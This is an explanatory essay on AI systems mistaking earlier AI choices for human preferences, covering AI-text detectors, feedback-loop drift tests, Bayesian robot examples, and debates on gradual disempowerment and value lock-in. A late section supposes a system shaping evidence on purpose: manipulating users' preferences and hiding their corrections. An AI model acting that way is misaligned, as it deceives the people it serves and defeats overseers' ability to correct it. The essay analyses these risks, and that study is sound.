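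Detectors of AI-written text can become much less accurate when a new model comes out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually worked on its next one. But when Meta moved from Llama 4 to Muse-Glimmer, the share of rewrites they caught fell from 99% to 3.8%. Running 23 detectors together, one for each version, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts.

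Nakajima and Mizuno also tried Pangram 3.3.2, which its maker has since retired. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. Rewrites are harder to detect than text an AI writes from scratch, because their content came from a person. Counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI does not solve the problem. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), doing so raised the false positive rate of another detector, GPTZero, about tenfold.

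These misses matter more as AI-written text becomes more common. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that AI has been the main author of about half of new English-language articles since early 2025. The share is lower across the whole web because that includes older pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of all web pages that crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

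Suppose AI wrote half of the texts a learner reads. If a detector catches 97% of the AI-written texts, about 3% of the texts that pass as human are really AI-written. If it catches only 20%, that share is 44%, and the learner could not safely treat a "human" verdict as evidence of what a person wants.

### Why a mug gives a detector so little to work with

A text detector adds up many weak clues. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, analyse detectors that score each token (a word or part of a word) and average the scores. The number of tokens such a detector needs is:

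n = (1 ÷ ρ) × ((z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) ÷ (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here μ₁ − μ₀ is the gap between the average scores of machine and human tokens, and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how much human and machine scores vary. z₁ and z₂ set the allowed rates of false alarms and missed machine text. ρ (rho) accounts for the overlapping information in neighbouring tokens.

In their simulated example, the gap is 0.25, both spreads are 1 and ρ is 0.54. The detector needs 298 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. On real text, with a false alarm rate of about 5%, the best of three freely available detectors caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens and 10.5% at ten tokens. Detectors trained for a narrow task need less text. Those in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) came close to their best performance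 on scientific writing at around 125 characters, or about 20 words.

Placing a chair by the window or setting a thermostat to 21 degrees is a single choice, like putting a mug on a shelf, without the hundreds of small decisions that give a text its style. If a robot copies Alice's habits, the gap in the formula is also zero, and no number of mugs would be enough to tell its choices from hers.

A whole house might offer more clues, such as perfectly even spacing or a heating log with every change on the hour. Code offers fewer clues than prose but more than mugs. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test for detectors of AI-written code, suggests cues such as long descriptive names, uniform comments and spotless formatting. These may add up over a whole file, but the choice between a numeric and a text ID contains none of them.

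Janga and Zhan's detector returns "insufficient evidence" for lengths at which it performs too poorly. A household robot could similarly mark the mugs' origin as unknown instead of attributing them to Alice by default.

### Catching a system that changes its own data

A learner can also look for a machine's influence in drift, the engineers' term for changes in data over time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates drift with an outside cause from drift caused by using the model. An ageing population is an outside cause for a hospital that predicts which patients will return, because it changes the data regardless of the model. Ordinary drift detectors respond to both kinds but don't distinguish between them.

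*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to separate them. For example, a lender's approvals might encourage similar people to apply.

1. The lender divides applications into groups, such as small and large loans. For a set period it predicts that everyone in one group will repay and that nobody in the other will, regardless of its best guess. Then it swaps the groups, and keeps swapping.
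2. It measures how the mix of applications changes between the start and end of each period.
3. It uses a statistical test to compare the changes that followed correct predictions with those that followed incorrect ones. A clear difference suggests that the predictions are changing who applies.

An outside cause, such as a recession, would be unlikely to follow the same timing as the swaps. The method is called CheckerBoard because the alternating predictions form that pattern.

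Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It detected strong feedback reliably and did better with longer periods. When there was no feedback, it raised a false alarm in 0–20% of runs. They then added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The method detected it almost perfectly in the loan and water quality data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely in the credit card data, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent.

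The experiment has to run before the feedback loop settles. When an ordinary predictor handled some of the cases, it soon pushed the data into a stable pattern, leaving no more drift to find. A standard detector that watches for rising errors could not replace the experiment. It missed the feedback in every test, because a self-fulfilling prediction can make errors rarer. Alice's thermostat had the same problem, since its predictions were perfect at any setting she would tolerate.

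CheckerBoard also requires deliberately wrong predictions. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this will sometimes be unethical or infeasible, and refusing loans to good applicants is an obvious example.

### Eleven mugs of unknown origin

If robot two can't find out who shelved the mugs, it can still account for that uncertainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice placed any given mug and a 90% chance that it was placed by a robot that always uses the right-hand shelf. As before, Alice puts a mug on her preferred shelf 80% of the time, and robot two initially considers both preferences equally likely.

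- If she prefers the right, the chance of finding a mug there is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.98.
- If she prefers the left, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.92.

Each mug on the right therefore multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.07. Eleven such mugs give odds of about 2 to 1 that she prefers the right, rather than 4.2 million to 1.

A mug on the left is much more informative, because only Alice could have put it there. It divides the odds by four, whatever share of the work the robot does. The table shows how the conclusion depends on that share.

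| Chance that Alice placed each mug | Eleven mugs on the right | Ten on the right, one on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 million to 1 for the right | 262,144 to 1 for the right |
| 50% | 86 to 1 for the right | 14 to 1 for the right |
| 10% | 2 to 1 for the right | 2.1 to 1 for the left |
| 1% | 1.07 to 1 for the right | 3.8 to 1 for the left |

In the bottom two rows, a single mug outweighs the other ten.

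This calculation assumes that the robot's policy is fixed and the mugs are independent, but neither is likely to be quite true. If robot one put every later mug beside the first, only the first mug counts as evidence. With a 10% chance that Alice shelved it, the odds are 1.07 to 1 however many mugs follow. If the mugs instead came in one batch, with a 10% chance that Alice shelved all eleven and a 90% chance that the robot did, the odds are only 1.01 to 1. If Alice had told the robot which shelf to use, its work would reflect her wishes and the calculation would understate the evidence.

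Robot two also needs to know its predecessor's habits, which is easier if the old robot was consistent. If robot two knew only that the old robot always used the same shelf, eleven mugs on the right would show which one, and the odds would still be about 2 to 1. A learner may also be able to identify the maker of a document. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It could not name the exact model for any text from a 2026 release, so it might recognize a predecessor's general style but not its particular defaults.

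The 10% is harder to find. A survey of GitHub can suggest a starting figure for code, but nobody has published one for kitchen shelves. Even a poor guess would be better than the usual assumption of 100%. Odds of 2 to 1 are uncertain enough that robot two would look for better evidence.

### Giving corrections more weight than silence

The easiest way for the robot to get new evidence is to watch what Alice changes. With the 10% figure, one mug that she moves to the left is about as much evidence as 22 undisturbed mugs on the right. The robot only has to notice that she moved it and leave it there.

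*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from corrections with asking beforehand. The agents served simulated users, 40 in household tasks and 20 in online shopping, and kept notes on what each user liked. Partway through, the users' preferences changed. The table gives the share of new tasks each agent then got right using only its notes, before and after it had a chance to learn the new preferences.

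| What the agent could learn from | Household, original preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no notes) | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after mistakes | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

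In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no notes. Once it was confident in its notes, it stopped asking and never found out that they were out of date. Robot two would fail in the same way at odds of 4.2 million to 1. Corrections, by contrast, reached an agent however sure it was.

Liang and colleagues also show theoretically why corrections matter. If a user's preferences change K times, an agent that updates after the first mistake following each change makes about K mistakes in total. Without corrections, the total can keep growing with the number of tasks.

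Both the experiment and the theory rely on users who report mistakes. The simulated users reported every one, but Alice would not. She might put up with a misplaced mug, or turn the thermostat to 25 when she wants 21. She also has to live with each mistake before the robot can learn from her correction.

### Asking

A learner can prevent its first mistake by asking a question. In the analysis by Liang and colleagues, each well-chosen question with m possible answers divides the remaining chance of error by about m, so two questions with four options each would cut it to roughly a sixteenth. In their experiment, the agents that could ask questions did much better at the start, before they had any notes. Hossain and colleagues' CAPTURE likewise followed fewer genuine changes when it could not ask.

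Asking takes Alice's attention. The method fails when she says yes without thinking, or when the robot is too confident to ask. It also fails if the question suggests its own answer. Alice is more likely to accept the old robot's choice if asked "Shall I keep the mugs on the right?" than if asked "Which shelf do you want the mugs on?", which doesn't favor either side.

### Small deliberate variations

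Instead of asking Alice, the robot could toss a coin to decide whether to put one mug on the left, then see what happens. As with exposure weighting in recommender systems, the test is informative because the mug's position doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of what Alice wants.

Usually, though, nothing will happen. Suppose that in any week Alice has a 30% chance of moving a mug from a shelf she dislikes, and never moves one from a shelf she likes. If she moves the mug back, the robot learns that she dislikes the new shelf. If she leaves it for a week, the odds that she prefers the right shelf fall only from 2 to 1 to 1.4 to 1. A second week without a move adds even less evidence if she hasn't noticed the mug.

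The best measured results are the simulated ones for CheckerBoard, which had far more data than a kitchen provides. The harm from testing also depends on what the robot varies. A mug in the wrong place is a small nuisance, but no robot should experiment with Alice's medicines or door locks. Even with mugs, she might reasonably object to secret tests in her kitchen, and if the robot told her about each test, it would in effect be asking her what she wants.

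### Places left to people

Alice could also keep one cupboard that no robot may touch, or one thermostat that only she can set. Whatever is there is her own work, so the robot needs no detector or record of individual objects. But she has to do that part of the tidying herself.

As in the thermostat model, even a small reserve of independent evidence could correct an inherited error over time, though much more slowly if Alice arranges her own cupboard to match the ones the robot tidies. The reserved cupboard may also hold different things, such as spices, and how she stores those is weak evidence of where she wants mugs.

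No published study seems to have tested reserved areas in homes. A software team could try the idea by letting only people write the project's instruction file, since coding agents follow a written rule even when all the existing code contradicts it. Someone would have to write the rules and keep agents from editing them.

### Snapshots from before the machines

A photograph of Alice's kitchen from before she owned a robot would show where she kept her mugs when nobody else was arranging them. Researchers who study AI-written text already use old data this way. Visokay and colleagues assume that hardly any web pages contained AI-written text before 2022, so most of the older pages a detector flags must be false alarms. They use those older pages, along with test sets of known origin, to correct the estimates for later years. Graphite ran three detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT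 and found false positive rates of 1.4–1.8%.

These snapshots measure a detector's errors, which is easier than measuring a person's wishes because human writing from 2021 is still human writing, while Alice may no longer want her kitchen as it was in 2021. Visokay and colleagues allow for detectors' error rates that may have changed since the early pages. A robot would similarly need to allow for changes in Alice's preferences, or it would act on ones she no longer has. An old photograph is still useful as a starting point that later machines did not influence, like the reference data that anchor a model's training.

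Keeping snapshots takes storage and raises privacy concerns, especially with pictures of people's homes. Some places also have no period before AI to record. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt coding agents either at the very beginning or after years of development. A project that began with an agent has no earlier human history to consult. Even when a project has a long human history, the first commit signed by an agent may not mark where that history ends, because earlier agents could have worked without signing.

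### Would constant questions defeat the purpose?

Alice bought a robot so she would not have to think about mugs. If it asked about every object in the kitchen, she might prefer one that guessed and was sometimes wrong. She would also start answering carelessly, which would make her answers as hard to interpret as her silence.

This is a good argument against asking about each mug, but one answer can settle where thousands of mugs go. Suppose that answering a question bothers Alice as much as five misplaced mugs, and that the robot puts away ten mugs a day. At odds of 2 to 1, it has a one in three chance of using the wrong shelf, or an average of 3.3 misplaced mugs a day. Within two days, not asking would be expected to bother Alice more than the question would.

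That assumes she has a preference. In the original story she did not much care, so the question would only bother her. If only one owner in ten cares which shelf the mugs are on, the average falls to one misplaced mug every three days, and the question takes 15 days to save as much trouble as it causes. It is still worth asking once about something the robot will do for years, but not about where to put a vase for one evening.

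The robot can also put off many questions. It can leave the mugs where they are, mark Alice's preference as unknown, and wait to ask until something depends on it. Good times to ask would be when Alice gets a new kitchen, or before the robot passes its notes to another system, which might treat a guess as fact.

An agent should sometimes ask a question even when it is nearly certain of the answer. If wrongly deleting a folder would be a thousand times worse for Alice than answering a question, the agent should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that she wants to keep the folder. An agent that had mistaken its predecessors' choices for Alice's could easily put that chance below 0.1% and delete the folder without asking.

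## Could this loop lead to a catastrophe?

Putting mugs on the wrong shelf does little harm, but the same mistake could do more damage in a town. Suppose planning software in Alice's town cuts the evening buses on a guess that few people want them. Residents buy cars or stay at home. The next planning system infers from the full roads and quiet evenings that residents like driving, and recommends more parking. After twenty years of building around cars, bringing back the buses would be expensive.

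That would be a real loss, but a local one. For the loop to cause a catastrophe, five things would have to be true:

1. AI systems do most of the arranging.
2. Later systems learn what people want mainly from the result.
3. Many systems make the same mistake.
4. People stop correcting it.
5. The mistake affects something important and is hard to reverse.

If each of the five links had a 50% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but there is evidence about some of the links.

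### How well does each link hold?

AI systems write most of the new code at some companies and, by Graphite's estimate, about half of new English-language articles. Elsewhere, people still shape most of their surroundings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that pay for human labour makes up about 60% of GDP in the United States and consumer spending about 70%. People therefore still provide most of the work and demand, though these figures predate the latest AI models.

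Few systems learn what people want mainly from the state of the world. Most also receive instructions, and coding agents nearly always followed a written rule even when all the existing code contradicted it. A town's planners would have complaints, surveys and election results as well as traffic counts. But these sources can also contain choices made by AI, which already answers some surveys and drafts some instruction files.

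The evidence that systems share mistakes is stronger, at least in code. When there was no existing code to copy, agents from two companies nearly always made the same choices. If a thousand towns used planning software with different tendencies, some would lose their evening buses and others would keep them, so people could compare the results. They couldn't make that comparison if all the software had the same tendency.

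Kulveit and colleagues also give an example of a trait that spread between companies. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this, so the case also shows people correcting a shared fault they could see.

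Faults that people can't see are more worrying. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that to control a system, people must be able to override it and to notice when they should. In its model, an assistant that pulls on its user's values as fast as it learns from them leaves the user twice as far behind a steadily changing world as they would be without the pull. The pull doesn't widen the gap between user and assistant, so disagreement would not alert the user.

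*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of lost control in a large set of real conversations with AI assistants. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. In user feedback data, potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, though the cause is uncertain. This is evidence that some people hand over important decisions, but not that people in general have stopped objecting. For example, the thermostat owners Kane and Sharma studied changed their settings nearly once a day.

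The last link has the least evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Depending on AI, or delegating to it for a time, is not enough. Nothing that the loop has affected so far comes close to this standard, since Alice can still move her mugs and a developer can still rewrite a file.

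Some choices become hard to reverse because so much else depends on them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. An Act of 1846 set a standard gauge in Britain, and later one gauge replaced more than twenty incompatible ones in the United States. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI training data and instructions to leave similarly lasting traces in later models. But the American railways show that people can replace an entrenched standard when they have a strong enough reason.

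### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles, that need disappears, and votes and purchases lose much of their influence. Something similar already happens in some states that rely on oil revenue. They depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they can more easily ignore what their citizens want.

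One institution might compensate for the failure of another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. They think that people can still intervene but that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss.

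Their argument does not depend on AI systems misreading people's surroundings, but mistaking AI systems' choices for people's could make the problem worse by corrupting the signals institutions use to correct themselves. If Alice's shopping assistant keeps buying whatever its predecessor bought, the shop's sales figures will count the assistants' habits as her demand. A manufacturer studying those figures would respond to the assistants while believing it was responding to her. Alice could keep all her money and still have less influence over what the shop sells.

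Few people have estimated how likely this danger is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant put the chance of catastrophe at 10% under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic safeguards, citing gradual disempowerment and value lock-in as reasons. This one person's estimate covers far more than the loop.

### How a mistake could become permanent

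An inherited error does permanent damage only if something prevents later generations from correcting it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what might stop them. He uses Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's definition of global value lock-in. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

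MacAskill's examples mostly involve people who entrench their values on purpose. A dominant government could give an advanced AI system a constitution to enforce and store copies of the system in several places. It could reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. Ten secure years might give the government the means to secure another 20, and then another 40, so it would not need to secure its power forever at the start. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity".

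Accidental drift could affect which values such a government chose to entrench. Suppose the drafters of its constitution asked AI systems what citizens wanted, and those systems had learned partly from choices made by earlier systems. The drafters could then make an honest mistake permanent, and every later check against the constitution would confirm it. This seems a more plausible route to lasting catastrophe than drift alone, because people would have to overlook the error only until someone locked it in. But this is conjecture, and it depends on AI systems and political conditions that do not yet exist.

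*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a slower process that needs no dictator, in which institutions adapt to people's values while assistants pull those values back. Suppose institutions adapt to people as fast as people adapt to their conditions. Without assistants' pull, social conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. The speed falls to a third if assistants pull as fast as they learn, and to a sixth if they pull four times as fast. Change never stops completely, and assistants that learn faster slow it less.

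### Why people may correct it in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even if people's labour became worthless, some people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. AI might produce most films and books, but people would still choose among them, and would copy people whose choices made their lives go well. Political and business leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The notes estimate that the disempowerment of everyone, despite well-aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

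Another argument in the notes is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This fits the evidence from code, where one sentence was enough to overturn a convention. But it works only if someone notices the problem. An adviser that learned Alice's wishes from its predecessors' choices could be truthful and still give her bad advice. The same notes describe how things might go wrong if people come to prefer advisers that play down long-term dangers, and treat warnings as attacks on their status.

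In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors replies that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might not solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if they all changed course but nobody gains by changing alone. Most residents of Alice's town might want the evening buses back, but each would keep driving until the service was good, and it could not become good until enough of them used it. Their assistants could report all this accurately without solving the problem.

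Jedlička objects instead that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812 to the film and television writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Countries also regulate AI differently, so the same failure is unlikely to happen everywhere at once. Both resistance and regulatory differences would help to break the loop, because protests provide new evidence of what people want and differences between countries reveal errors that uniformity would hide. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment. The textile workers could also see the looms they objected to, but few people would protest against a default setting they had never noticed.

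*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that permanent value lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. According to the paper, only a sudden leap in AI capability might make this even remotely possible, and such a leap is unlikely.

Designers can also follow Shah's advice to treat an inferred wish as a first guess instead of a final goal. Even if they don't, the status quo bias Shah describes would make sudden destruction less likely, though it would also preserve old mistakes.

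The slow pace of institutions helps too. If Alice's town revises its transport plan every five years, residents have years to complain or vote out the council before another system builds on the last one's mistake. A software agent that starts a new session every five minutes would go through the loop more than 500,000 times in that period. Slow institutions therefore protect roads much more than they protect codebases and assistants' notes.

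### If a system shapes the evidence on purpose

These errors are accidental, but a system could also shape the evidence deliberately, or learn to do so without intent because training rewarded the results. If its score depends on how satisfied people appear to be, it could raise the score by influencing what they see, what they can choose or what the records contain. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites research suggesting that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable.

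A system that benefited from false evidence about what people want might have a reason to hide corrections. The old robot has no such reason when Alice moves a mug, because its error is accidental. If a system did hide corrections, a steady supply of new evidence from people would no longer guarantee that the error faded, and the system's own labels would be unreliable too. People would need evidence that the system could not alter, such as independent surveys or records held elsewhere. The experiments on code, memory and household robots do not show how likely this is, because none tested for a system protecting false evidence.

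### How much loss counts as a catastrophe?

Marklund and colleagues propose a way to distinguish catastrophes from ordinary harm. Their definition compares three values. Each is the expected total of how good future events are by the designer's standards, with later events counting for less.

- **Performance (V)** is the expected value if people deploy the AI system.
- **Baseline value (V∅)** is the expected value if they do not.
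- **Orthogonal value (V⊥)** is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is independent of their preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

Performance is η-catastrophic if:

V ≤ V∅ − η × (V∅ − V⊥)

η (eta) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far performance has fallen from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase has caused harm, but η is close to 0. Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value instead of the worst possible outcome, which a malicious system would aim for, because they are concerned with systems that cause disaster while pursuing something else.

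They illustrate the definition with Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. A player spends a long time building a city and can then deploy an AI assistant to help. The game world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 types of block. A very short program can fill every cell at random or fill them all with air, but either would destroy the city. A program that produced parks and fine buildings would be much longer because it would have to describe them. The fall from baseline to orthogonal value is therefore roughly the loss of the whole city. The orthogonal value is still better than that of the player's worst nightmare, a city in which every building looks like a giant spider, because a random process would almost never build one.

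In this example, only people have improved the world before the assistant arrives. The definition still works if an earlier AI system did some of the building, because a district the player loves counts in full no matter who built it. The definition also uses the player's true preferences, so misattribution can't distort it directly. But someone who has to estimate the baseline could see warehouses that an earlier assistant built in place of parks and wrongly conclude that the player likes warehouses.

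A lower baseline also makes later systems look less harmful. Once the parks are gone, a new assistant that keeps the warehouses does no damage by this measure, although the player is worse off than before the first assistant arrived. Small losses can also add up. Suppose each successive system destroys a tenth of the value between its own baseline and the orthogonal value, and nobody repairs the damage. No single system is worse than 0.1-catastrophic, but 65% of the original value is gone after ten systems and 90% after 22.

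Comparing every system with the world as it was before the first system was built would reveal the total loss. But this baseline would need updating as people's wishes changed, and it would have to include later improvements that people value, whoever made them.

The loop alone seems unlikely to destroy everything of value. AI systems learned most of their defaults from human work, so a town arranged by AI would still have homes, shops and roads that people could use. Residents would also object long before their town resembled a random heap of blocks. A moderate loss spread across many places is easier to imagine, particularly if each step is too small for anyone to challenge.

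### Early signs

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the balance of human-made and AI-made content, and the complexity of laws. These figures would show how much AI systems arrange, but not whether later systems mistake those arrangements for people's wishes. Other signs would be more direct evidence of the loop, though each could also have an innocent explanation.

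| Early sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People override AI choices less often | They have stopped checking, or given up | The system has improved |
| Homes or codebases become more alike | Systems share the same defaults | People have adopted a useful standard |
| Fewer stored preferences trace back to something a person said or did | Systems are learning from their predecessors | People have had little new to say |
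| People's fresh answers differ more from what the system predicts | Inferred wishes have drifted away from real ones | People have recently changed their minds |

A test could help explain a fall in thermostat overrides. With owners' consent, the manufacturer could occasionally set the heating two degrees off and time how long people take to correct it. If they corrected it as quickly as they used to, overrides probably fell because the thermostat's ordinary settings had improved. If they took much longer, they might have stopped paying attention or become used to a wider range of temperatures.

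To test whether household robots make people more alike, researchers could compare homes that use one maker's robots, homes that use another's, and homes with no robot. If each maker's customers became more alike but people without robots did not, shared defaults would be a likely cause. A sudden change after a software update would be further evidence, as in the tests that Qiu and colleagues ran on chatbot conversations. Researchers would have to start while many homes still have no robot, to have a comparison group.
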